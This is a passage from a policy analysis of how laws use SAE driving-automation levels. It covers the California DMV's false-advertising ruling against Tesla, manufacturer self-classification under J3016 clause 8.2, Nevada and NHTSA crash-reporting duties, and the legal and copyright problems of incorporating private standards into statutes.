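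The California DMV's case concerned what Tesla had published on its website since May 2021. The department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) lists the product names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department alleged that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published this, and still could not. Tesla's website carried disclaimers, but the department argued in its 2022 complaint that they contradicted the advertising without curing it, The Drive reported.

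According to WardsAuto, Tesla argued that "self-driving" was "aspirational" and not deceptive, that the state had implicitly approved names it had tolerated for years, and that banning them would infringe its freedom of speech. Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, refused to dismiss the case in June 2024 and heard the evidence over five days in July 2025.

She proposed her decision that November. Electrek, a trade site openly critical of Tesla, gives the fullest account of her reasoning in *FSD false advertising case*. She found that "Autopilot" was not plainly false but was misleadingly ambiguous, because a reasonable person could believe that the car did not need constant attention. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally, and that the sentence about the driver's seat described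 a future aim. Cox pointed out that Tesla had written the sentence in the present tense.

According to CBT News' *California judge orders Tesla to revise self-driving claims within 90 days*, Cox also used the levels, finding that "Autopilot" misrepresented the technology because it did not enable the cars to operate at Level 3, 4 or 5. The department's announcements refer only to "state law", so it is not clear whether the finding depended on the 2023 section and its definition of Level 2.

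Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the California DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not have its licence suspended.

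Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling. It filed in the Superior Court of California, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's complaint that the department labelled it a false advertiser without proving that any consumers were confused. Tesla had hired a polling expert for the hearing, according to the same article, and its own poll found that the systems' names had left about a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the suit.

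Tesla's complaint is weaker than it sounds if the legal test is what a reasonable person could believe, because a regulator can then rely on the words themselves and use surveys only as support. But Tesla is right that showing a name is misleading doesn't show that it misled a driver, and the outcome of a separate case depended on a similar distinction.

### The buyers' lawsuit

People who had bought Tesla's driving packages also sued, claiming that the company had misled them about whether its cars could drive themselves. To sue as a class, they had to show that they had seen the same statements. In August 2025 a federal judge partly granted their request to do so. *Class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) explains that Tesla sells directly to customers, so its website was the main source of detailed information. The judge thought it reasonable to infer that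 almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on a package would have read the description there.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in October 2026 and broke up the class. It found no proof that every member had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have since asked the full court to reconsider.

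The appeals court's ruling makes it harder for buyers to sue as a group, which leaves more of the policing of names to regulators. The court did not decide that the advertising was accurate.

### China's permitted words

China's regulators went further than California's and told carmakers which words to use. In March 2025 three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 whose driver-assistance feature had been on shortly before the crash. At a meeting the following month, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers to stop using the terms "autonomous driving", "smart driving" and "advanced smart driving" to advertise such features. Carmakers were instead to state the level of automation and call the feature assisted driving.

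In China's national taxonomy, which closely resembles J3016, Level 2 is called "combined driver assistance". The ministry made this technical name the approved advertising term. California's section 24011.5 uses Level 2 to define which features it covers, but lets companies choose any name that does not mislead. The UK plans to reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, without using levels.

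The Chinese approach is easier to enforce, because an official only has to look for the forbidden words. Its benefit to drivers probably comes more from the word "assisted" than from the level number. In the MIT survey, "Assisted Driving" was the best understood of the plainer terms. However, it described Level 1 there, and people were much less sure what they had to do at Level 2.

### Brand names, levels and blame

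On this evidence, brand names and sales messages confuse drivers about their cars more than the levels do. People expected very different things from systems at the same level when the names differed. The words Cox condemned were not SAE's either, since SAE advises against "self-driving" in J3016. Drivers also get bad information that has little to do with levels or brand names. Singer and Jenness cite a study in which researchers posed as customers in the Boston area and found that many car salespeople described safety-critical systems inadequately or wrongly.

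It is less certain that this confusion causes crashes. In 2017, US investigators named overreliance on Autopilot as a factor in a fatal crash, and one member of their board worried that the name might lead drivers to stop paying attention. That is plausible, but the investigators had not measured the name's effect.

The levels contribute less directly. A law that applies only from Level 3 up gives a company a reason to keep its feature at Level 2 and to make it sound more advanced. Electrek accuses Tesla of wanting to advertise its systems as autonomous while having the state regulate them as driver assistance. How far a company can choose its own level is a separate problem, but while it claims Level 2, a regulator can hold its marketing to that claim. Level 2 by definition requires a human to supervise the feature, so a name that suggests otherwise is misleading by the company's own account.

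In California, the level therefore helped the case against the marketing. Consumer groups used it in their complaint, legislators used it to define which features the naming rule covers, and the judge reportedly used it to assess how far the product fell short of its name. It gave them an industry-written description of the product, though none of them strictly needed it. Cox could have compared "Full Self-Driving" with Tesla's own instruction to keep watching the road, and the department could probably have won on the general advertising rule alone.

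Writing a level into a statute could also make marketing more persuasive. An advertisement calling a car "Level 3 under Nevada law" would be accurate if the maker had classified it correctly, but many buyers would think Nevada had tested the car. California's legislators guarded against a related problem in section 24011.5. A company that gives buyers the required notice still owes them the same duty of care, so it cannot use the notice as a defence after a crash.

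So far, there is more evidence that the levels have restrained marketing than that they have lent it authority, but the restraint was slow. Tesla began using the name Autopilot in 2014. California's Department of Motor Vehicles began investigating in 2021, and Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing in early 2026.

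## Whether a manufacturer can choose its own legal category

Tesla's own claim of Level 2 made it easier for California to challenge the company's marketing. Relying on a manufacturer's claim is riskier when the level also decides which safety rules apply, because the company then supplies the fact that determines which rules it must follow. Under J3016, a manufacturer decides what job to leave to the human and must give the feature the level that matches.

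### Clause 8.2

The heading of clause 8.2 in the 2021 edition begins "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured", and ties each level to the manufacturer's design intent. SAE International says this is because nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify or verify the level of an automated driving system. The levels differ largely in who must respond when something goes wrong, so a test drive without problems reveals little about a system's level. SAE expects the manufacturer to assign the level based on its knowledge of how it designed, developed and tested the feature.

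A feature's SAE level does not automatically change when it performs worse than its maker intended. If a maker designs a feature for Level 5 and the car then meets a road it cannot handle, the feature does not drop to Level 4. SAE calls it "incorrect" to class a Level 4 prototype as Level 2 simply because a test driver has to supervise it.

Outsiders can still dispute the level a manufacturer assigns to a feature. A feature that sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback is not Level 4, even if it is marketed as Level 4. Design intent is a fact about the product that engineering records can prove or disprove, but it is difficult for a regulator to check because the manufacturer holds those records.

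Canellas and Haga objected to clause 8.2 because of its effect on drivers. One car can have features at several levels, and the manufacturer defines each of them, so the driver has more states to keep track of and is less sure which one the car is in.

### Two cars in Nevada

Nevada's statute applies to Level 3 and above. Because it uses the phrase "designed to function," a court would look to the manufacturer's design whichever edition of J3016 applied.

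Suppose two cars drive down the same street in Las Vegas. Both steer themselves, stop at red lights and turn at junctions while a person behind the wheel watches the road and occasionally steps in. One is privately owned and has a feature that its maker sells as Level 2. The other is a prototype that its maker intends to run as a Level 4 taxi. Each clips a parked van, causing $2,000 of damage and no injuries. The duties below come from the Nevada Legislature's chapter on autonomous vehicles.

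| Duty | Privately owned Level 2 car | Level 4 prototype |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million in insurance, self-insurance, cash or bond before testing | Does not apply | Applies |
| A human operator who can take immediate manual control | Does not apply, though the owner is still the driver under ordinary traffic law | Does not apply if the car can reach a minimal risk condition when its system fails |
| A report to the state within 10 business days of a test crash | Does not apply | Applies, because the damage exceeds $750 |

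The owner of the Level 2 car must still insure it and deal with the crash like any other motorist. But the special duties the state imposes depend entirely on what each maker designed its system to do, so an observer on the pavement could not tell which car they cover.

Nevada would let the prototype's maker remove the human operator from the car, while the Level 2 car needs its driver. Read literally, the chapter also requires the prototype to be able to reach a minimal risk condition even when an operator is on board. A company whose early prototype cannot yet do that could not legally test it as a Level 4 vehicle, so it has a reason to call the project driver assistance.

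One reason to treat the two cars differently is that the prototype's maker plans to remove the human, and the state may want to know how the car performs before that happens. This reason is weaker if the maker of the Level 2 car also plans to remove the human and expects to do so through a software update in three years. Today's feature is Level 2 if the later one is a separate feature, but it looks like a Level 4 prototype in the hands of customers if it is an early version of the later one. Clause 8.2 gives no test for deciding whether the two features are separate.

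### Tesla's letters to California

California's DMV faced this problem when Tesla extended its driver assistance to urban roads with City Streets, a feature of its "Full Self-Driving" package. The feature would have needed a testing permit if it had been classified as Level 3.

In November 2020 Tesla told the department that the software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones and several other hazards, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In a December letter quoted by Electrek, Tesla said it did not expect changes that "would shift the responsibility for the entire DDT [dynamic driving task] to the system". The final release would therefore still be Level 2, and Tesla would develop "true autonomous features" through its iterative process. CarBuzz's *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving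 fallacy we all knew* noted that Tesla reported no test driving on California's highways for 2020.

Meanwhile, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was telling the public to expect Level 5 by the end of 2021. State officials asked Tesla about this on a call on 9 March 2021, and the California DMV (2021) later released its notes after a public records request. CJ Moore, answering for Tesla's engineers, said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that the company was at Level 2. The pilot then had 824 vehicles in 37 states, most of them in California, and employees drove 753 of the vehicles. Participants had driven more than 153,000 miles, and Tesla was about to roughly double the number of participants.

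Moore's reason for choosing Level 2 differed from the one in the December letter. Moore said the car would have to go one or two million miles between driver interventions to reach a higher level, which is a measure of performance. The letter's reason was based on who was responsible for the driving, and only that reason fits clause 8.2. By Moore's reasoning, any Level 4 prototype that still needed frequent help would be Level 2, which is the mistake SAE warns against.

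Miguel Acosta, who headed the department's autonomous vehicles branch, wrote to Tesla on 21 April, noting that the company had reiterated its Level 2 classification, "notwithstanding other public messaging", and that it would seek permits if it developed features "characterized as SAE level 3 or higher". He did not specify who would characterise them. Hawkins reports in *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos* that by January 2022 the department was "revisiting" its decision not to regulate the software.

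### Where Tesla stands now

Tesla's ride service in California uses a Level 2 feature, as its customers there still do. Electrek reported that Tesla obtained a charter-party permit, the kind a limousine company holds, in March 2025. Tesla began operating under it that July. In early 2026 Tesla told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates such services, that it lacked the permits for autonomous rides. A safety driver used the Level 2 system from the driver's seat on every trip. EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) explains that this classification exempts Tesla from the safety reporting that applies to its competitors Waymo and Zoox.

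Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether the exemption should continue (Electrek, *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency*, 2025). In a February filing, Tesla (2026) agreed with the ride-hailing company Lyft that Level 2 cars should stay outside the commission's autonomous vehicle programmes, because the state's vehicle code does not class them as autonomous. Tesla said it would accept reasonable rules on driver assistance if the commission considered them separately. In an earlier reply opposing proposals from Uber and Waymo, it had also pointed out that it trains its drivers and tells passengers that the car uses a Level 2 system. Waymo also has a commercial interest, since it already bears the cost of reporting.

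In Texas, Tesla has described its Austin ride service as autonomous since it opened in June 2025. Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxis' keep crashing despite 'safety monitors'* reports that the company moved the safety monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat. Tesla then began filing federal crash reports for an automated driving system, after years of filing only for driver assistance. In January 2026 it started offering rides in a few cars with no safety monitor on board, according to Claims Journal (2026). Digital Journal's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that by November Tesla had put a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals into service in some US cities.

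Features at different levels of automation can share hardware and software, so this does not prove that Tesla has misclassified its California cars. But the two services use the same app, and in 2025 the clearest difference for a passenger was where the supervisor sat.

California has since given companies more reason to keep a feature at Level 2. In April 2026 the department announced stricter rules for autonomous vehicles in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company now has to test with a person in the vehicle, then without one, before it can deploy commercially. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) puts the minimum testing before driverless commercial service at 100,000 miles for a light vehicle and a million for a heavy one. A company with a permit must have it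 modified before changing the automation level, which can require more test miles, more documents and additions to the safety case. A company that sells a Level 2 feature faces none of these requirements until it decides, or a regulator establishes, that the feature is no longer Level 2.

### The federal crash reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires crash reports for both Level 2 systems and automated driving systems, but the duties for automated driving systems are stricter. The order takes its definitions of the levels from the April 2021 edition of SAE's J3016. Like SAE, NHTSA classifies a prototype by its intended final form, so a system that its maker intends to become an automated driving system already counts as one, even with a safety operator in the car.

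For either category, a company named in the order may have to report a crash if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It has five days to report if the crash kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes involving these systems, but not Level 2 systems, go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Damage of $1,000 or less also counts if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

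In the Las Vegas example, the prototype's maker would have to report the damaged van to NHTSA, and the Level 2 car's maker would not.

NHTSA attributes the stricter duties to the higher level of automation. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also describes a practical difficulty. Private owners have most Level 2 cars, and some of these cars record and transmit little data, so a manufacturer may never learn that its system was on.

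The 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June and reduced the duties for both categories. For the most serious crashes, the original order had required a first report within one day and a fuller one after ten (NHTSA, 2021). It had also covered Level 2 tow-aways, which are now reportable only if the crash meets another of the criteria. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change and argued that the department should strengthen the programme. For automated driving systems, NHTSA introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

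NHTSA acknowledges that, under earlier versions of the order, companies reported some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. It is working with them to correct the records. These misclassifications are good evidence that self-classification produces errors, but weaker evidence of evasion, because a company trying to reduce its duties would have no reason to put a Level 2 system in the stricter category.

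### How much the existing checks can do

Defenders of self-classification can point out that regulators do not have to accept a company's label. They can also cite the 2016 federal policy, which had NHTSA review companies' choices, although the agency could only give advice and could not reclassify a vehicle.

False statements can also lead to punishment. In Nevada, knowingly falsifying a document submitted to the motor vehicle department is a gross misdemeanour, and any violation of the chapter can bring a fine of up to $2,500. But a company that treats its car as Level 2 has no testing documents to submit, so it may avoid the duties without making a false statement to the state. The federal order is better designed because it covers both categories, so a company reporting a serious crash has to tell NHTSA which kind of system was running. Failing to answer truthfully can bring a penalty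 of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The best defence of classifying a system by its design intent is that any rule has to classify the system before anyone can test it. When a company asks to put its first prototype on the road, the car has no driving record, and the company's plans are almost the only evidence of what the car will become. This justifies relying on design intent at first, but the argument is weaker for a feature that thousands of customers have used for years, because by then a regulator has other evidence.

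### Other ways to classify

An agency could instead classify cars by how they behave, but Moore's figure suggests this could take about three million miles of driving. The agency would have to observe that distance without an intervention to be 95% confident that a car needs help less than once in a million miles. Three million miles is roughly twenty times what the City Streets pilot had driven by March 2021, and a major software update could make the agency start again. The result would still not show whom the maker expects to respond when the system fails.

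Checking whether a feature performs particular manoeuvres is much easier. Koopman's proposal would regulate Level 2 features that turn at intersections like Level 3, so it would have covered City Streets. The rule would also cover a company that supervises its drivers well, and another company might design its feature to fall just outside the rule. But an official could apply it without knowing what the manufacturer intended.

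A legislature could instead have an agency assign the category, as British ministers will once the UK scheme is in force. The agency would need engineers who could assess the company's records, and applicants would have to wait for a decision. Nevada's legislators let the motor vehicle department license independent certification facilities, which allows a limited outside check. But the department's regulations may also let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and certification applies only to vehicles that already count as autonomous.

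The law could also keep design intent as the test but let the agency decide what the intent was. The agency could look at engineering plans, sales contracts and executives' public statements, and require the company to explain any conflict between them. In 2021, Musk's promises would have suggested that City Streets was a prototype, while Moore's answers would have supported Level 2. California's officials had both and could have made a formal finding.

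For crash reports, the simplest remedy is probably to impose the same duties on both categories, so that a company gains nothing by choosing the lower one. NHTSA could start by restoring the requirement to report tow-away crashes for Level 2. Equal duties would not work for every requirement, since legislatures are unlikely to require $5 million in insurance from everyone who buys a car with lane-centring and adaptive cruise control.

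## Who controls the text after it becomes law

Manufacturers classify their own features using SAE's definitions, which SAE can change, as it did in September 2026. Whether a new edition changes a state's law depends on how legislators worded their reference to J3016 and on whether the constitution lets a private committee amend a statute this way. SAE also owns the copyright in J3016, so people have to consult a privately owned document to find out what some statutes mean.

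### Fixed and updating references

A fixed-edition reference names one dated edition, and later revisions do not affect the law. California's legislators used one to tie their naming rule for Level 2 features to the April 2021 edition. An updating reference includes later editions, either automatically, usually through a phrase such as "the most recent edition", or only after an official approves the new text.

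Federal agencies have to use fixed references in their regulations. Under part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), incorporation "is limited to the edition of the publication that is approved". To adopt a newer edition, an agency must publish a notice, amend its regulation and file a copy of the new text. These rules do not govern statutes, so Congress and state legislatures can word their references differently.

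The drawback of a fixed reference is that it may not be updated. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Matter incorporated by reference*, which lists the outside documents incorporated into the federal rules on truck equipment, still included an SAE document on vehicle wiring from October 1981. Automated driving has probably changed more since 2016 than truck wiring has since 1981.

In Nevada, a new edition of J3016 becomes law only if the motor vehicle department approves it by regulation. The Legislature also left the department to decide whether a document counts as a "subsequent version" of J3016, which could become difficult if SAE and ISO ever replaced their two equivalent documents with a single one under a new title. The same chapter of state law delays regulations on testing and operation for at least 180 days after the department adopts them. If that delay covers the approval of a new edition,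 companies would have at least that long to prepare.

The SELF DRIVE bill has a more elaborate procedure. The version that the U.S. House of Representatives received in February 2026 requires the Secretary of Transportation to publish a review of the "clarity and objectivity" of any new SAE definition of an automated driving system within 180 days of its release. The Secretary may also send SAE suggestions. A separate clause gives the Secretary 120 days after SAE revises a definition to decide whether to change the bill's own terms. If the Secretary decides not to, the April 2021 definitions stay in force.

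Oddly, the decision is due before the review. If the bill had been law when SAE published its latest edition on 20 September 2026, the decision would have been due by 18 January 2027 and the review by 19 March. If Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, the 120 days for that edition would already have run out. The bill does not specify whether the Secretary could still adopt that edition.

The review is also narrow. A new definition could be clear and objective and still remove thousands of vehicles from the safety rules, but the Secretary would not have to report that effect.

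The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), Representative Vince Fong's U.S. House bill on automated trucks, is simpler. It defines Levels 4 and 5 by the April 2021 edition "or subsequent editions of J3016 adopted by the Secretary", and sets no deadlines. But its definition of an automated driving system, which also covers Level 3, cites J3016 without a date. If the bill became law, lawyers could argue about which edition defined Level 3 until the Secretary adopted one.

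### One definition under each method

The choice of method can matter a lot. For example, the 2021 edition of SAE's definition of "minimal risk condition" requires the vehicle to stop, while the 2016 edition does not.

Suppose three states passed almost the same law in 2017. Each required a driverless shuttle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, as defined in J3016, when its system fails. A company runs the same shuttle in all three. If a sensor fails, the shuttle slows to walking pace, flashes its lights and keeps moving until an employee climbs aboard. The company can argue that this meets the 2016 definition, because a crash at walking pace is less likely and less serious. It doesn't meet the 2021 definition, because the shuttle never stops by itself.

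| Reference in the state's law | Position of the shuttle after April 2021 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 edition | Arguably still lawful | The legislature, in 2017 |
| The most recent edition | Unlawful until the company redesigns it | The SAE and ISO working group |
| The 2016 edition, or a later one the state approves | Arguably lawful until the state approves the 2021 edition, then unlawful | A state official |

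The new definition is probably better, since an inspector can easily see whether a shuttle has stopped. An automatic update would have given the second state a clearer law, but it would also have put the company in violation overnight, without a vote, a hearing or any change to the statute's text. SAE's revisions do not always make the law stricter. The same edition widened the category of vehicles designed to be driven only by an automated system.

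Nevada's legislators avoided this problem by writing their own definition of a minimal risk condition. Approving a later edition would change what "automated driving system" and the automation levels mean in Nevada, but not how a vehicle must respond to a failure.

### Private parties as lawmakers

An automatic update may also be unconstitutional. The leading federal case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), which the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) summarises. Congress had let a majority of the coal producers in a region set wages and hours for all of them. The Supreme Court struck this down as a denial of due process because it gave power over businesses to private persons whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to theirs. Congress then passed a new law under which a public commission set coal prices with the producers' help, and the Court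 upheld it.

The doctrine that grew out of these cases still bans giving a private actor "unsupervised governmental authority," as the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) puts it. A private body may advise as long as an official makes the decision.

How much the official has to do is less clear. In 2025 the Supreme Court considered the role of a private company that estimates the cost of federal telephone and internet subsidies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these estimates to set charges on telecoms firms. If the FCC takes no action within 14 days of publishing them, they count as approved. The Court still held, by six votes to three, that the company only advised and the FCC decided. On that reasoning, Congress might be able to let new SAE editions take effect unless the Secretary objected in time. But a cost forecast is easier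 to describe as advice than a definition that determines who must obey a law.

Lower courts disagree about private enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the enforcement powers of a private authority that polices horse racing, as FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) explains. The court accepted the authority's rulemaking because Congress had let a federal agency override its rules. Oklahoma lost a challenge to the racing law in another appeals court and petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court for review in May 2026, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The rulemaking half of the Fifth Circuit's decision is more relevant to J3016, because SAE writes definitions but does not enforce them.

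State constitutions impose their own limits, which matter more for now because the vehicle laws in force are mostly state laws. The closest precedent is a Pennsylvania case about Mary Ann Protz, who injured her knee at work in 2007. State law required a doctor to rate her impairment using "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association (AMA). A rating below 50% let her employer limit how long it paid her, and the doctor rated her at 10%. The guide was in its fourth edition when legislators passed the law in 1996, but the doctor used the sixth.

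Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck the provision down. Wecht (2017), in *Mary Ann Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board*, reasoned that the AMA could have written a formula under which almost everyone, or almost no one, reached the 50% mark, and could have issued new editions every ten years or every ten weeks. The legislature had given it no policy to follow and had not required it to hold hearings, accept comments or explain its decisions. Wecht did not accuse the AMA of abusing this freedom, but he thought its good behaviour did not resolve the constitutional objection.

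The employer argued that the choice to use up-to-date medicine was itself a policy decision. Wecht called this circular, because any legislature that hands over its power has in some sense decided to do so. He confirmed that legislators may adopt an existing private standard, but not future changes to it "sight unseen" without criteria to restrain whoever makes them.

The legislature responded in 2018 by naming the sixth edition, second printing, and lowering the threshold to 35%. Sherri Connelly, who was injured at work in 1994, then made the opposite complaint, that a fixed edition may become obsolete. McCullough (2026), in *Sherri M. Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*, rejected it in August, following earlier rulings that the legislature exercises its power, rather than transferring it, when it chooses an existing edition. Pennsylvania can therefore keep a fixed edition in law even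 after the science has moved on, but a law that automatically adopts new editions may be unconstitutional.

New Mexico's courts, by contrast, upheld a reference to the latest edition of the same AMA guide in 1996. The risk of writing "the most recent edition of J3016" into a statute therefore varies by state. A court that rejects such a reference may also strike down the provisions that depend on it. Wecht concluded that the Pennsylvania provision made no sense without the guide and struck out the whole section. A court might do the same to a vehicle law that lost its definition of an automated driving system.

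Nevada's clause is much safer. The department has to approve each new edition, so a public official is responsible for the change.

### Loper Bright and the agency's reading

Officials can also change a law's practical meaning by interpreting it. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, a federal court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

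Suppose Congress enacted the SELF DRIVE bill and a carmaker disputed whether its new feature performed the driving task "on a sustained basis". Before 2024, NHTSA, the road safety agency, could probably have settled the dispute with a reasonable interpretation. Now a judge would decide, and might well consult the explanatory notes in J3016. The judge could end up giving the committee's explanation of its own words more weight than NHTSA's interpretation.

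*Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), sensibly advises Congress to get definitions right in the statute, but its reason, that Congress can no longer leave them to agencies, goes too far. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to give a term its meaning. Both House bills would do this by letting the Secretary adopt later SAE definitions. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a term merely because Congress left it vague.

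The decision does not bind state courts interpreting state statutes, so it changes little in Nevada. It will matter most if Congress puts the levels into federal law, because NHTSA would then have a harder time correcting a mistake in the definition.

### Free to read, but still copyrighted

SAE lets anyone download J3016 for free, but it keeps the copyright and could start charging. A publisher who wanted to print the definitions in a handbook of Nevada traffic law would need SAE's permission or a legal defence such as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Nevada's legislators named the 2016 edition, so a motorist looking up the definitions has to find that edition rather than the current one.

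Most standards in federal regulations are harder to get. The Office of the Federal Register requires incorporated documents to be "reasonably available" to the people they affect, but this has never meant free of charge. For the SAE documents in the truck rules, eCFR lists a postal address in Pennsylvania for obtaining copies. Readers can also inspect the documents at the agency's offices in Washington or through the National Archives.

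Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit founded by Carl Malamud, objects to this and posts such documents online. Its copy of the Society of Automotive Engineers' *SAE J565*, a headlamp switch standard named in a federal safety rule, has a cover sheet headed "Legally Binding Document" that warns of criminal penalties. Several of the main court cases on the subject began with Malamud's postings or his requests for documents.

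The oldest of the leading cases is *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002). Peter Veeck ran a website about north Texas and posted the building codes of two small towns, Anna and Savoy. The towns had adopted a model code written by a private organisation, which claimed copyright infringement. The full Fifth Circuit ruled for Veeck, holding that once the towns enacted the code, its text was their law and anyone could copy it as such. But the majority distinguished model codes, which are written for governments to enact, from outside standards that a law merely refers to. Nevada's statute merely refers to J3016, but SAE lists helping lawmakers among its reasons for writing the document, so J3016 does not fit neatly into either category.

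In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that nobody could own the annotations to Georgia's official code, which summarise court decisions and other material. Georgia had claimed copyright in them, but the commission responsible for them was an arm of the legislature, and copyright law does not count legislators as authors when they write in their official duties. SAE's J3016 committee has no official power to make law, so the ruling does not by itself remove SAE's copyright.

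The closest case to J3016 is *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023). Three standards bodies sued Malamud's group for posting standards that governments had incorporated by reference. The federal appeals court in Washington held that free, noncommercial posting of such standards was fair use. It found little evidence that the postings had hurt sales, and noted that standards bodies often replace the editions named in law, so their customers may want newer ones. The court did not decide whether the standards had lost their copyright, so a company that wanted to sell copies could not rely on this ruling alone.

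In October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to order UpCodes, a for-profit website, to take down standards that had become part of building codes. She found, at an early stage of the case, that posting them was probably fair use. The standards body appealed.

None of these appeals court rulings binds judges in Nevada, which is in the Ninth Circuit. That court held in 1997 that the AMA did not lose the copyright in its list of medical procedure codes when a federal agency required doctors to use it. Someone who posted J3016 in Nevada as part of the state's law would probably rely on fair use and might well win.

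The EU's Court of Justice addressed the problem in a case about the right to see official documents. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. Companies can follow such standards to show that their products meet EU law. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In March 2024 the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required the disclosure of the four requested, without ruling that they lacked copyright. ISO and its sister body for electrical standards later sued the Commission over the release of standards that contain their material. The judgment does not cover J3016, because it is not a harmonised standard.

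### Who pays for the drafting

Standards bodies reply that someone has to pay for their work. Volunteers write the text, but staff organise meetings, edit drafts and keep hundreds of documents up to date. Sales of standards cover much of that cost at some organisations. If anyone could post a standard for free as soon as a legislature adopted it, the bodies would earn the least from their most useful documents. They might then depend on government grants or charge people to join committees, which would favour large companies.

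The concern that organisations would stop drafting standards if they lost sales is serious, particularly for those that write little except codes for governments to adopt. The majority in *Veeck* doubted that drafting would stop, because industries have their own reasons to want common standards. The 2023 ruling adds some evidence for that view, since years of free posting had not clearly reduced sales. The concern is weaker still for J3016 because SAE already gives the document away. A free copy elsewhere costs SAE no direct sales, though it would lose some control over how people reproduce the document.

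The Pro Codes Act, a bill that standards bodies support, would let them keep their copyright in a standard after a government adopted it, provided they let the public read it online for free. In July 2024 a majority of the House voted for the bill, but it fell short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Public.Resource.Org and many librarians oppose the bill because it would let people read a law on its owner's website without ensuring that they were free to copy, search or annotate it. SAE's J3016 would probably already meet the free-access condition.

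### Copying the definition into the statute

A legislature can avoid much of this by writing the definition out in full, as the Uniform Law Commission did for most of its terms. Motorists can then read the law in one place for free, and judges know which words to apply. Only a vote of the legislature, not a decision by a private committee, can change the text.

Copyright is a small obstacle to enacting SAE's definitions. SAE could object to a state that reproduced all of J3016, but it would have less basis for objecting to a few short definitions. Under *Veeck*, anyone could copy the enacted text.

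SAE's definitions depend on one another. The definition of "automated driving system" uses the term "dynamic driving task", whose definition uses "object and event detection and response". A legislature that copies only the first has to define the others itself or leave a judge to find them. It also leaves out SAE's explanations of matters such as sleeping users and design intent. The Uniform Law Commission dealt with this by pointing judges to J3016 in its comments, so they can still use the private document, but only as guidance.

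Copied text goes out of date just as a fixed reference does, and the problem is harder to notice because the statute gives no date to compare with SAE's latest edition.

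## How NIST and ISO documents enter AI legislation

Legislators drafting AI laws also borrow from outside documents. Some borrow a definition, usually of an "AI system", to help decide what the law covers. Others borrow a method of managing risk, and either require companies to consider it or protect those that follow it. Drafters of vehicle laws could take only definitions from SAE's J3016, because it contains no instructions for making a car safe.

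### Who writes the documents

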